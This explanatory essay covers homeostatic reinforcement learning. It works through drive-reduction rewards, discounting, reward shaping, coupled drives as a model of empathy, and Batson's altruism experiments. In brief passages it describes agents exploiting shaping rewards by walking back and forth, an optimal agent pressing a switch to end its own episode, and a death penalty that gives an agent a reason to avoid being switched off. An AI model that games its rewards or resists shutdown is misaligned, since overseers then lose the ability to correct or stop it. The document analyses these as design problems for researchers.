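The starting drive is fixed and 1−γ is positive, so raising the return is equivalent to lowering the sum. For a path that ends anywhere else, the right-hand side has an extra term, −γ^T d_T, and the two goals can conflict. Compare an agent whose drives are 4, 0, 0, 4 with one whose drives are 4, 3, 2, 1. With γ at 0.9, the first has the smaller sum of discounted drives (3.24 against 5.61) but also the lower return (0.76 against 2.71). The extra term is what the agent would lose if it stayed at its last drive for ever. Whether the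 return or the sum is the better measure here depends on what happens to the drive after the path ends.

The condition on the end point sits awkwardly with an animal, which uses up energy all the time and never arrives at the set point for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that the internal state in the original model stays fixed unless the agent acts, so that an agent need only reach the set point once and then do nothing. They replace separate steps with continuous time and let the internal state drift by itself. In Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the result for an endless life is

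V = d + ln(γ) × J

where V is the return from now on, d the present drive, and J the total discounted drive over the rest of the agent's life. Since ln(γ) is negative, the agent again does best by keeping J small. No condition on the end point is necessary, provided the drive cannot grow without limit, because discounting shrinks any distant drive to nothing. The same is true of the step-by-step identity when T is infinite.

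An endless life is also an assumption. Laurencon and colleagues mention that an internal variable may cause the agent's death if it becomes too large or too small, but their integral still runs to infinity. In their simulation, an agent looks for two resources in a square field. Early on, its stores of both fall below zero, which they call a "shock state". The agent keeps exploring until it has learned where the resources are.

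Friston, in his review for eLife, also found it "a little self-evident" that optimal control can be applied to homeostasis. He has a point, since the equivalence follows from the definition of the reward in a few lines of algebra. But the algebra also shows the conditions under which the equivalence holds, and a designer has to choose two of them, the discounting and the treatment of the last state.

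### Why the theory needs discounting

Without discounting, 1−γ is zero, the middle terms of the identity vanish, and the return is d₀ − d_T, which depends only on the first and last drives. Both agents in the table then get 4, and so would an agent that nearly starved on the way. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk over hills from a drop-off point to a pick-up point. A walker who wants to spend as little time as possible high up should go straight down and stay at the bottom until it is time to leave. But if every climb and descent counts equally whenever it happens, the total is just the net change in height, and all routes are equally good.

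Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards, but the argument explains animal discounting only if animal brains compute reward from *changes* in the drive. An agent that is instead punished at every step by the amount of its drive prefers early recovery even without discounting. Under that rule, the prompt agent in the table gets −2 and the slow one −6.

They also write that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly. The preference for early relief still holds, but maximising the return is no longer exactly equivalent to minimising the sum of discounted drives. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first two drives after the initial one are weighted 2 to 1 in the sum of discounted drives but 3 to 1 in the return, so the two measures can rank a pair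 of paths differently.

Any γ below 1 makes the prompt agent better off, but its advantage shrinks as γ approaches 1, from 0.38 at γ = 0.9 to 0.04 at 0.99 and 0.004 at 0.999. An agent that learns from noisy experience might not detect the smallest of these. But discounting too heavily makes an agent shortsighted. With γ at 0, the return is d₀ − d₁, so the agent takes whatever action lowers its drive most on the next step. It would never learn to warm itself before an injection of ethanol, as Mansfield and Cunningham's rats did, because warming up raises the drive first. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as another case in which the best path leads away from the set point for a while. A higher temperature helps the body clear an infection, which brings the other variables back to their set points sooner.

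Keramati and Gutkin predict that, because of discounting, the order of outcomes matters. If an animal will receive one outcome that lowers its drive and another that raises it by the same amount, it should take the one that lowers it first. With γ at 0.9, moving the drive from 4 to 2 and back to 4 gives a discounted return of 0.2, while moving it from 4 to 6 and back to 4 gives −0.2.

A second prediction separates their agent from older models, in which an animal acts only when a variable falls below a limit. Suppose a lever delivers one gram of food per press for an hour and an eighth of a gram afterwards. In the older models, the animal changes from a slow steady rate of pressing to a faster one. The drive-reducing agent waits for its usual interval, gets much less than it expected, and presses several times in quick succession to get back to the set point. It then settles at a rate slower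 than this burst but faster than its original rate.

In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, discounting mattered less than the theory suggests. An agent started 30 units from its set point, knowing nothing about the consequences of its actions, and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Random steps rarely go far in one direction, and each outward move was punished, which made the agent less likely to move outwards from that state again. Agents without discounting also kept away from the extremes. They conclude that an animal can learn to avoid fatal states without ever visiting them. However, only the agent's own actions changed its internal state in this simulation. An agent whose energy drains over time can reach a fatal state by failing to find food.

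### Shaping, and a cost for every step

Designers often give a learning agent small extra rewards for progress, a practice called *shaping*. A robot that gets a reward only for reaching a distant door may never find it, so the designer also rewards each step towards it. Like the chess program that earns points for captures, the robot may then collect the extra rewards instead, for example by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

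γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

These additions don't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition preserves the best policy in every environment.

If the potential is minus the drive, so that states nearer to the set point have a higher potential, the shaping term for a step from drive d to drive d′ is d − γd′. The drive-reduction reward is then

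d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1−γ)d′

On each step, the agent's reward is a shaping term minus a penalty of 1−γ times its new drive. In the table, the shaping terms add up to 4 for both agents. The penalties add up to 0.2 for the prompt agent and 0.58 for the slow one, which accounts for the whole difference between their returns.

An agent that lived forever and was rewarded only by the shaping term would have a return of d₀ whatever it did, so it would have no reason to eat. A homeostatic agent looks after itself only because of the cost, and the shaping term just helps it learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that several learning algorithms make the same updates with shaping as they would without it if they used the potential as their initial estimate of each action's value. A homeostatic agent therefore learns as if it already had a rough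 idea that states with a low drive are good. This may be why Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, found that rewarding the change in drive worked best of the homeostatic rewards they compared, in agents that had to learn to move a simulated body.

*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns numerical summaries of the shape of data, considers the same kind of reward for improving an objective step by step. Only the final result matters in that setting, so the leftover terms under discounting are an error. The paper suggests rewarding the final result alone or adding a potential-based term.

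The penalty on drive also matters when a designer adds drive reduction to a task's reward. Suppose a robot has a drive of 5. It can recharge at once and stay by the charger, for a return of 5, or it can keep working for 0.1 per step while its drive stays at 5. Working forever returns 0.1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.99 but only 1 when γ is 0.9. The robot should therefore work in the first case and recharge in the second, although the task and the needs are the same. The discount factor determines how much a need weighs against the task. A designer who wants the drive only to speed up learning should use d − γd′ instead, which doesn't include the penalty. A designer who wants the robot to protect its battery even if it earns less task reward needs the penalty, and should choose its size deliberately.

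The bound on total drive reduction is useful when the agent also earns other rewards. Metoyer adds drive reduction to the reward for solving a small puzzle. Drive reduction can earn at most 0.75, so an agent that never solves the puzzle cannot earn more than that in total. If some way of solving it earns more than 0.75, the best policy must solve it, though a learning algorithm may fail to find that policy.

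### How the end of a life counts

An agent that lives forever has the same best policy whether its reward is the reduction in drive or the negative of the new drive level, r = −d′. The return from reductions equals the initial drive d₀ plus 1−γ times the return from levels, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They can rank policies differently when the agent's life can end.

Suppose an agent gets no further reward after it dies. If the reward is the change in drive, dying at drive d is equivalent to staying at d for ever, because a constant drive also gives no reward. If the reward is instead minus the drive level, staying at d gives −d on every step, while death gives zero from then on, the same as staying at the set point for ever.

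Whether an agent is rewarded for its level of drive or for the change in it can decide whether it chooses to live. Suppose an agent has a drive of 2 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. It can either die on the next step, at a drive of 4, or settle at a drive of 1 forever. If the reward at each step is the negative of the drive, the discounted total is −4 for dying and −10 for living, so the agent does better by dying. If the reward is the reduction in drive, the totals are −2 for dying and +1 for living.

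In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. They define death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state that it cannot leave and that has a reward of 0. The agent avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or positive, but seeks death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour, although subtracting a constant from every reward makes no difference to an agent that cannot die.

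Rewards for drive reduction can be positive or negative, so neither theorem applies directly, but the identity does. An agent that dies at its present drive gets 0 from then on, while one that lives gets its present drive minus the weighted average of its later drives. Death is therefore better whenever that average is higher than the present drive. A hungry agent with food in reach does better by living. A sated agent can only get hungrier, so it does better by dying at the set point, before its drive rises. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly and had a switch to end its episode would eat first and then press the switch.

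In practice the effect is often small or impossible to exploit. In Yoshida and Man's grid world, where energy is continuous, the reward is the fall in scaled drive, which is 100 times the squared deviation from the set point. A well-fed Possessor drifts between about 0.05 below the set point and 0.05 above it, so its scaled drive averages about 0.08. Dying at the set point would gain it about that much, whereas a meal that takes its energy from −0.3 to −0.2 earns 5. But the agent can't die there, because the episode ends only when its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The scaled drive is 100 at those limits, so starving always carries a large penalty. The reward discourages death only when the cause also raises the agent's drive first, so it would not discourage a well-fed agent from walking off a cliff.

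In the simpler food-sharing world, a Possessor at High loses nothing when the Partner starves and the run stops. Yoshida and Man describe no separate penalty for an ending and no bonus for staying alive. Suppose they had added a bonus of 0.01 per step. They define the drive as the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the Possessor loses 2.94 in reward when it drops to Low and regains it, slightly discounted, by eating on the next step. A PASS carries a 10% risk of such a drop, so it reduces the Possessor's return by about 0.003 on average. By alternating EAT and PASS, the Possessor could keep the run going indefinitely, for a return of about 0.85. By always eating, it would get about 0.2 before the Partner starved. It would therefore do best to feed the Partner, even if the Partner's drive didn't count towards its reward. Yoshida and Man's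 conclusion that sharing requires an internalised motivation for the well-being of others thus depends partly on survival itself earning no reward.

A designer who wants the agent to value survival has to add that explicitly. The smallest change to the theory is to treat death as another internal state, with a drive higher than that of any living state. Dying then brings a large negative reward, immediate death is worse than any life, and the return still cannot exceed d₀. A bonus b for every step alive also works if it is large enough, but it raises the bound to d₀ + b/(1−γ), and without discounting there is no bound. Yoshida (2018) instead makes survival the objective and derives the reward from it. The agents in that paper learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable. Under all three approaches, discounting still gives little weight to a distant death.

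The designer must also decide how to treat time limits. Yoshida and Man stop a run of the food-sharing world after 2,000 steps even if both agents are well. Metoyer treats running out of time as a true ending, so the drive at that moment counts as if it lasted for ever. The learning algorithm can instead add its estimate of the reward the agent would have received afterwards, which suits an agent whose life is meant to continue. If switching the agent off ends its episode, a penalty for death gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, unless the designer exempts shutdown from the penalty.

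## Adding a partner's deviation to the drive

The return identity holds for any non-negative number, as long as the agent's reward is the fall in that number from one step to the next. A designer can therefore include a partner's needs in the drive. The results about discounting and the last state carry over to this *coupled drive*, D, so an agent rewarded for lowering D does best by keeping it low.

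But there are several ways to bring in the partner's needs. They lead to different behaviour, most clearly when the agent is hungry too.

### Four constructions

Two agents each have one internal variable, with deviations x_self and x_partner. The agent's own drive is the square of its deviation, which is what the drive function gives for one variable when n = 4 and m = 2.

In *observation without coupling*, the agent perceives the partner's internal state, but its reward is still the reduction in its own drive. The partner's energy level is just part of what the agent observes, like the position of the food.

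The *weighted sum* adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = d(self) + w × d(partner)

The *coupling weight* w sets how much the partner's drive counts. Yoshida and Man use this form with w = 0.5. When the Partner goes hungry, the drive used to compute the Possessor's reward changes, but the Possessor's energy doesn't. Yoshida and Man nevertheless describe this as coupling one agent's internal state to another's.

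Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, write a similar sum as (1 − λ) × self + λ × other. Their agents play a game for payoffs and have no bodily needs, but the arithmetic is the same. Dividing by 1 − λ gives self + w × other, where w = λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.3 corresponds to a w of about 0.43. The researchers confirmed in simulation that only the ratio of the two weights affects which action an agent prefers. The overall size of the weights affects how consistently the agent picks that action.

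In a *joint distance*, the partner's deviation goes inside the root, as though it were another variable of the agent's own body:

D = (x_self⁴ + w × x_partner⁴)^(1/2)

In the last construction, an *altered internal state*, the partner's need changes the agent's own internal state or its reading of that state, and the agent computes its usual drive from the result. In the simplest version, the agent's effective deviation is x_self + c × x_partner, where c is a constant, and its drive is the square of this sum.

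The table gives the reward for three events, with w and c both set to 1.

| Construction | Partner goes from 2 to 1, own deviation 0 | Partner goes from 2 to 1, own deviation 3 | Own deviation goes from 3 to 2, partner at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation without coupling | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Joint distance | 3 | 0.79 | 4.19 |
| Altered internal state | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The three coupled constructions are consistent when the helper has no needs of its own but differ when it is hungry. In the weighted sum, the two drives are separate terms, so the helper's hunger doesn't affect the reward for helping. In the joint distance, the helper's own deviation makes the square root less sensitive to the partner's, so helping reduces the drive D only from √97 ≈ 9.85 to √82 ≈ 9.06. With an altered internal state, the deviations add up before squaring, so each makes D rise more steeply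 with the other, and helping reduces D from 25 to 16.

Keramati and Gutkin wanted a single animal's unrelated needs to lower the reward of an outcome, and the joint distance extends this property to a partner's needs. The partner's hunger takes the place of the animal's own thirst, so a needy partner reduces the reward for the agent's own meal from 5 to 4.19. With m = 1, there is no root and the joint distance becomes a weighted sum.

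The root doesn't affect a single choice between eating a piece of food and passing it on, because the action that leaves the smaller value under the root also leaves the smaller D. It matters when helping competes with a reward that isn't computed from D. Suppose the agent could earn a task reward of 1 in the time that helping takes. With the weighted sum, it helps whether or not it is hungry. With the joint distance, it helps when sated, because helping is then worth 3, but keeps working when hungry, because helping is then worth only 0.79.

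An agent whose internal state is altered by its partner's deviation can lower its drive by overeating instead of helping its partner, a problem the other constructions avoid. If the agent is at its set point, its partner has a deviation of 2, and c = 1, the agent perceives its own energy as two units too low. When it eats two units, its perceived energy returns to the set point and the drive falls to zero, but the partner is as hungry as before. In the weighted sum, the same meal would raise D from 4 to 8. A designer can remove this incentive to overeat by computing the agent's own shortfall separately and never letting it go below zero, but the result is then much closer to a weighted sum.

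### Do hungry animals help less?

In *Negative energy balance hinders prosocial helping behavior*, Pozo, Milà-Guasch and colleagues (2023) measured how readily a free mouse released a cagemate trapped in a restrainer. About 42 per cent of mice with unlimited food became helpers, releasing their cagemates sooner. The prospect of company afterwards didn't explain this. The helpers' levels of the stress hormone corticosterone changed in a way that the researchers interpret as a sign of emotional contagion.

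Food restriction and type 2 diabetes both reduced helping. So did artificially activating the AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger.

Hunger weakens the free mouse's response to its cagemate's confinement, as the joint distance predicts, even though the hunger is unrelated to the confinement. This result counts against the simple explanation that hunger alters the mouse's internal state in a way that makes helping more rewarding.

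It doesn't rule out the weighted sum, because helping may have drawbacks that grow with hunger. Pozo and colleagues infer from measurements of blood glucose and of energy-carrying molecules in the forebrain that the decision to help uses a lot of energy. An effort that uses half a unit of energy adds 0.25 to a squared drive at the set point, but 3.25 at a deviation of 3, which would be enough to cancel the reward of 3 in the table. A hungry mouse may also prefer to look for food. An experiment to separate the two forms would have to make releasing the cagemate almost effortless and leave the free mouse nothing better to do. Hunger should then make no difference to helping under the weighted sum, but should still reduce it under the joint distance.

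### The helping threshold

Suppose an agent with a weighted sum and squared drives has one portion of food, of size k, and both agents will still be short of their set points after eating it. If the agent eats the food, D falls by

x_self² − (x_self − k)² = k(2x_self − k)

If it passes the food on, D falls by w × k(2x_partner − k). Passing is better when

w > (2x_self − k) / (2x_partner − k)

For two equally hungry agents, the threshold is 1, so an agent that gives its partner less weight than itself eats first. With x_self = 2, x_partner = 4 and k = 1, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, so an agent with w = 0.5 would give the food to its partner.

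After the first pass, the partner's deviation is 3 and the threshold is 3/5, so the agent eats the next unit. If one unit arrives at each step and neither agent uses any energy, the sequence is pass, eat, pass, pass, eat, pass, with rewards of 3.5, 3, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Both agents finish at their set points. No other order gives a higher discounted return, because the largest reductions in drive come first.

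When food is too scarce to satisfy both agents, w determines how they share the shortage. With small portions, the agent gives each one to itself or its partner, whichever reduces D more, until x_partner is about x_self/w. At w = 0.5, the partner therefore ends up about twice as far from its set point as the agent. When food is plentiful, w matters far less. An agent half a portion below its set point gains nothing by eating, because a meal would replace its shortfall with an equal excess, so any positive w is enough to make it feed a hungry partner instead.

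The threshold also depends on the exponents. If each drive equals the deviation, every portion is worth the same until the agent that eats it reaches its set point. The threshold is then 1 however hungry the partner is, and an agent with w = 0.5 shares only what it can't use. In the joint distance with n = 4, the threshold is 15/175, or about 0.09, when the agent's deviation is 2 and its partner's is 4, compared with 0.43 for the weighted sum. If the agent is at 3 and its partner at 2, the joint threshold is 4.3 and the weighted-sum threshold is 1.7. A steeper drive makes the agent respond more strongly to which of the two is worse off. The effect of a coupling weight of 0.5 therefore depends on the shape of the drive.

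### Yoshida and Man's experiments

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor in the food-sharing world. One regulated only its own energy. Another could also see the Partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see the Partner's level but had the coupled drive with w = 0.5, which they call affective empathy. The fourth, "full" version had both.

They trained 20 Possessors of each kind and measured how long both agents stayed alive, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Runs were long with coupling. Without it, Possessors rarely chose PASS and runs stayed short, even when the Possessor could see that the Partner was at Low.

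The uncoupled Possessor let the Partner starve even though this ended its own run. If the Possessor always eats, it reaches High after one step and stays there, where its drive is 0.05 instead of the 3.00 it would have at Low. In the identity that Metoyer states, only the weighted average of the later drives counts, and 0.05 is the lowest that average can be. The Partner's death changes the number of terms in the average but not its value.

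Coupling changes which states are good:

| Possessor | Partner | Own drive | Coupled drive, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Low | High | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 3.00 | 4.49 |

A Possessor that always eats now ends up in the second row when the Partner's energy drops, with a coupled drive of 1.55 instead of 0.08. If the Partner starves there, the 1.55 counts as though it lasted forever, with no added penalty for the death itself. The Possessor therefore has a reason to keep the Partner's energy High, and the Partner survives as a result.

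A PASS to a Partner at Low gives the Partner an average of ten steps at High, which discounting at 0.99 reduces to about 9.2. The Possessor runs a 10% risk of spending one step at Low before it can eat, so passing is worthwhile when 9.2 × w is greater than 0.1, which means w must be above about 0.011. Yoshida and Man's value of 0.5 is more than forty times that. Their experiment shows that a coupled agent learns to help when helping does it very little harm. It doesn't test how an agent behaves near the threshold, or when the Possessor needs the food it passes.

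Seeing the Partner's energy made coupled agents more efficient, but it made no difference without coupling. When both agents are at High, the coupled drive rises by 1.47 if the Possessor chooses EAT and the Partner's energy drops, and by 2.94 if it chooses PASS and its own energy drops. A Possessor that can see the Partner's energy should therefore eat until the Partner drops to Low, then pass, which means about one PASS every eleven steps. A Possessor that can't see it has to pass as a precaution. The trained agents behaved roughly this way. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed often and gave the Partner more food than it needed, while those that could were more likely to pass when the Partner was at Low.

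In the grid world, helping takes longer. The world has five positions in a row, with the Partner confined to the left end and the food at the right. To deliver food, the Possessor must pick it up, walk four steps left, pass it over and walk four steps back, which takes ten steps in all. The Partner uses 0.03 of energy in that time and gains 0.1 from the meal, so one Possessor can easily keep both of them alive. Again, only coupled Possessors learned to do this. In a variant where the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from outward signs, runs without coupling lasted about 300 to 370 steps on average. A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors can have provided almost no food.

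Possessors that were coupled but couldn't see the Partner fed it at many different energy levels, which made the Partner's drive vary more. An unneeded meal does harm in this world because it takes the Partner above its set point.

The last world is a two-dimensional field in which both agents can move, collect food and hand it over. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and depends on the other agent for food. At each step, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that an accident drops an agent to that level. With w = 0.5 and the same scaling as in the grid world, a meal that lifts an injured partner from −0.7 to −0.6 is worth 6.5 to the helper, while a meal that takes the helper itself from −0.1 to 0 is worth 1. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner and get it moving again, but uncoupled agents did not, even when they could see the partner's energy.

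### A controller with its parts exposed

Yoshida and Man's agents are neural networks that learn from experience, so it is hard to trace why one chooses PASS at a given moment. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a much smaller agent that learns nothing and follows hand-written update rules. At each step, the agent simulates possible sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted effect on a few of the agent's own internal quantities, including valence (how good its condition is), arousal and an error in its energy budget.

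The agent computes a distress signal for itself, which is its shortfall from the set point, and another for its partner. It adds them as

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

so λ here has the role of w. The coupled distress then lowers the agent's prediction of its own energy and feeds into valence and arousal. This makes the agent an example of an altered internal state, although the partner's distress doesn't change its true energy. The equations also have a side effect. When the predicted energy is too low, the agent corrects its estimate upwards at the next step, so a distressed partner tends to make the agent overestimate how well fed it is.

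In the simpler of two tasks, the agent has one item of food and can eat it, pass it to its partner or wait. The agent's energy starts at 0.55 and the partner's at 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sanyal calculated that the best action changes from eating to passing at a λ of about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent eats and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. At λ = 0.95, the agent passes the food and ends at 0.54, while the partner ends at 0.44. Most of the change in the agent's preference comes through valence.

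This threshold is much higher than 0.011 partly because the single item can feed only one of the agents, but the shape of the drive also matters. Distress is the shortfall itself, not its square. If the agent only minimised coupled distress, and both agents stayed below the set point, it would switch at λ = 1 however hungry the partner was. The valence and arousal terms complicate the score, but the threshold is still close to 1. Squaring the shortfalls would have lowered it further because the partner's need is greater.

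The other task is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. The agent starts in the middle and looks ten steps ahead. Without coupling it fetches the food and eats it, while with coupling it carries the food to the partner and hands it over after nine steps. The partner finishes with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745. The partner's death doesn't end the agent's episode in either task, so the agent can't be helping merely to keep the episode going.

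Sanyal then varied λ and the metabolic load, which combines the energy used in living and moving with the energy in food. At low load, the agent helped at every positive λ tested, from 0.25 to 1, so the threshold for helping could be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. At medium and high load it never helped, even at λ = 1. A likely reason is that λ multiplies the relief the agent expects to bring. If the agent can't bring any relief within the time it looks ahead, a larger λ makes no difference. The agent's own loss also rose sharply at the highest λ, so raising λ harms the agent even where helping is possible.

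To test what caused the helping, Sanyal made targeted changes to the agent, modeled on brain lesions. Disconnecting the coupling abolished helping in both tasks, as did feeding it a wrong value for the partner's energy. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, had no effect. The tasks involve no chance, so all 64 runs of each condition gave the same result and amount to a single observation.

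The lesions show that the coupling produced the helping and that the agent depended on correct information about its partner. Sanyal also draws the stronger conclusion that the coupling is more than a social reward under another name, because the agent's score has no term for the partner's welfare. This is doubtful, because the energy-budget error in the score is the coupled distress itself, with a weight of −0.4. The score therefore includes −0.4 × λ × the partner's distress. The lesions can't settle the point either, since deleting an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare would also abolish helping. The design does change how the partner's need reaches the score, and so how that need interacts with the agent's other needs.

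### Helping without coupling

In all these experiments, agents that could see a partner's need but had no coupling did not help. In the food-sharing and grid worlds, this follows from the set-up. The Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy, and the Partner has no actions that could affect that energy, so information about the Partner is of no use to the Possessor. In Sanyal's agent, setting λ to zero removes the only path from the partner's state to the score. Sanyal acknowledges this and writes that the work does not show that observation can never support helping in richer systems.

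Observing a partner could support helping if the partner's condition affected the agent. Yoshida and Man's field world comes closest to this, because a partner that survives could later rescue the agent. But the incentive is weak, because with γ at 0.99, rewards more than about a hundred steps away have little weight, and the chance of an accident within a hundred steps is only about 5 per cent. The partner would also need to have learned to rescue others. It is therefore not surprising that the agents never learned to rescue each other in training.

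Albarracin and colleagues studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which partners can respond to each other. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agents with λ = 0 never cooperated with each other, even when they could learn to predict one another's behaviour. With the same ability to predict, agents with λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

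Albarracin and colleagues conclude that prediction doesn't produce cooperation unless agents also give weight to their partner's outcomes. But the agents in this comparison considered only the current round, where defecting always gives a self-interested player a better outcome than cooperating. No prediction about the other player could have changed a self-interested agent's choice, just as no information about the Partner could have changed the uncoupled Possessor's.

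Looking further ahead increased cooperation when the partner reciprocated. Against *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when they considered one round and 95 per cent when they considered two. They also earned about half a point more per round when they considered two. Within a single round, cooperating with a partner who is expected to cooperate is justified only if λ is above 0.4. The partner's expected response in the next round gave agents with λ = 0.3 the additional reason they needed to cooperate. When the partner's behaviour hardly depended on the agent's last move, looking further ahead reduced cooperation slightly.

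With the same payoffs, even an agent with λ = 0 has a reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat if it looks two rounds ahead. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next earns the agent 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent needs to know how its partner will respond, but its reward doesn't have to include the partner's.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents a learning method based on this kind of reciprocity. Its agents learn to cooperate from their individual rewards alone, without communicating or having access to one another's policies. They can also teach ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate when those learners would otherwise settle on not cooperating, both after training and while still learning themselves.

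Reciprocity requires a partner that can give something back or withhold it. The Partner in the food-sharing world can't do either, and neither can an injured agent that will never be able to return help. To make an agent help such a partner, a designer has to make the agent's reward depend on the partner, whether through a coupled drive, a bonus for each act of helping, or a bonus for survival in a world where both agents live or die together.

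## Does a coupled drive amount to empathy

Yoshida and Man call the partner's term in the coupled drive "affective empathy". Psychologists use "empathy" for several things, and they disagree about whether any of them leads people to help others for the others' sake. The disagreement matters here because a coupled agent that feeds its partner only to lower its own drive may stop as soon as it finds an easier way to lower it.

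### What psychologists mean by empathy

*Emotional contagion* means catching someone else's feeling quickly and unintentionally. For example, babies in their first week cry when they hear another baby cry. *Perspective taking* is the more deliberate act of imagining how a situation affects the person in it.

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) describe two responses to someone in need. *Personal distress* is feeling anxious, upset or disturbed. *Empathic concern*, which they call empathy, is feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards the person. Both can be unpleasant, but Batson and Shaw hold that personal distress makes people want their own distress to end, while empathic concern makes them want the other person's suffering to end.

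Observation without coupling falls short of perspective taking, because the agent only reads a number. Yoshida and Man's other variant, in which the Possessor has to infer the Partner's energy, comes closer. The Possessor learns how its energy shows in its outward expression, then interprets the Partner's expression as if it were its own. Adam Smith, whom Batson and Shaw quote, would have considered this the wrong approach. He wrote that to sympathise with a man whose son has died, I have to imagine being that man, with his character, and not what I would feel if I lost a son. The Possessor's method works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression.

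Contagion would require the helper's own condition to change. When the Partner goes hungry, the Possessor's energy doesn't change, so the weighted sum isn't contagion. Sanyal's agent is closer to contagion, because the partner's distress lowers the agent's prediction of its own energy.

The coupled drive most resembles personal distress, because a partner's need raises a quantity that the agent is built to lower. Yoshida and Man begin their abstract by observing that people often feel personal distress at the suffering of others and are moved to help.

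But the resemblance is loose, because in the food-sharing and grid worlds the "affective" Possessor has no input that carries the Partner's energy level. During training, the coupling determined which actions earned reward, and the Possessor learned a habit of passing food. Once training is over, nothing inside it changes when the Partner drops to Low. A person has to have some sense of another's need to be distressed by it. "Affective empathy" here names a term in the reward equation, and the trained agent need not have any response that corresponds to it.

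### The case that the agent helps only itself

A critic could argue that the agent acts to lower its own drive, and that feeding the partner is one way to do so. On this view, if there is an easier way, the agent will take it and leave the partner hungry.

The premise that the agent acts to lower its drive is literally true of Sanyal's agent, which chooses actions by their predicted effect on itself. It is less clearly true of Yoshida and Man's neural networks, which repeat what earned reward in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* covers two proposals that fit such networks. Piccinini and Schulz (2019) argue that reward can teach an organism to want another's well-being for its own sake. They count this as "non-classical" altruism because the desire concerns someone else, even though it came from a selfish process. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015)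 point out that some helping may be pure habit, with no desire behind it, which would make it neither egoistic nor altruistic. The Possessor that passes food without seeing who needs it seems closer to acting from habit.

Nobody disputes that feeding the partner lowers the drive. Experiments can test the further claim about easier ways to lower it. Batson and Shaw define an *ultimate goal* as something a person wants for itself. A person can bypass a goal that is only a means to something else. In their example, Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, who could take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets, she walks past Frank to invite John.

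People who want to end their own distress at someone's suffering can help, let somebody else help, or get away from the sight of it. Getting away is useless to people who want the other person's suffering to end. Making it easy to get away should therefore reduce helping only among those who help for their own relief.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in a series of experiments that began in 1981. In the first, 44 women watched a recording, which they believed was live, of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she attempted a task. Elaine, who was working with the experimenters, appeared to find the shocks very unpleasant and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each participant if she would take Elaine's place.

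Some participants had learned that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, while the others were free to go. People generally feel more for those who resemble them, so the experimenters varied empathy by showing each woman a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either much like the participant's own or very different.

| Percentage who agreed to take the shocks | Elaine unlike the participant (low empathy) | Elaine like the participant (high empathy) |
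|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18 | 91 |
| Difficult escape | 64 | 82 |

Being able to leave easily sharply reduced helping among women who felt little empathy for Elaine, but not among the others. Each group had only eleven women, but later experiments with a different kind of need and a different escape arrangement gave the same pattern. The exception was an experiment in which participants expected shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson's theory allows for this, since a stronger wish to avoid pain can outweigh a real wish to help. A coupled agent would similarly refuse to help whenever helping raised its own drive by more than w times the relief to its partner.

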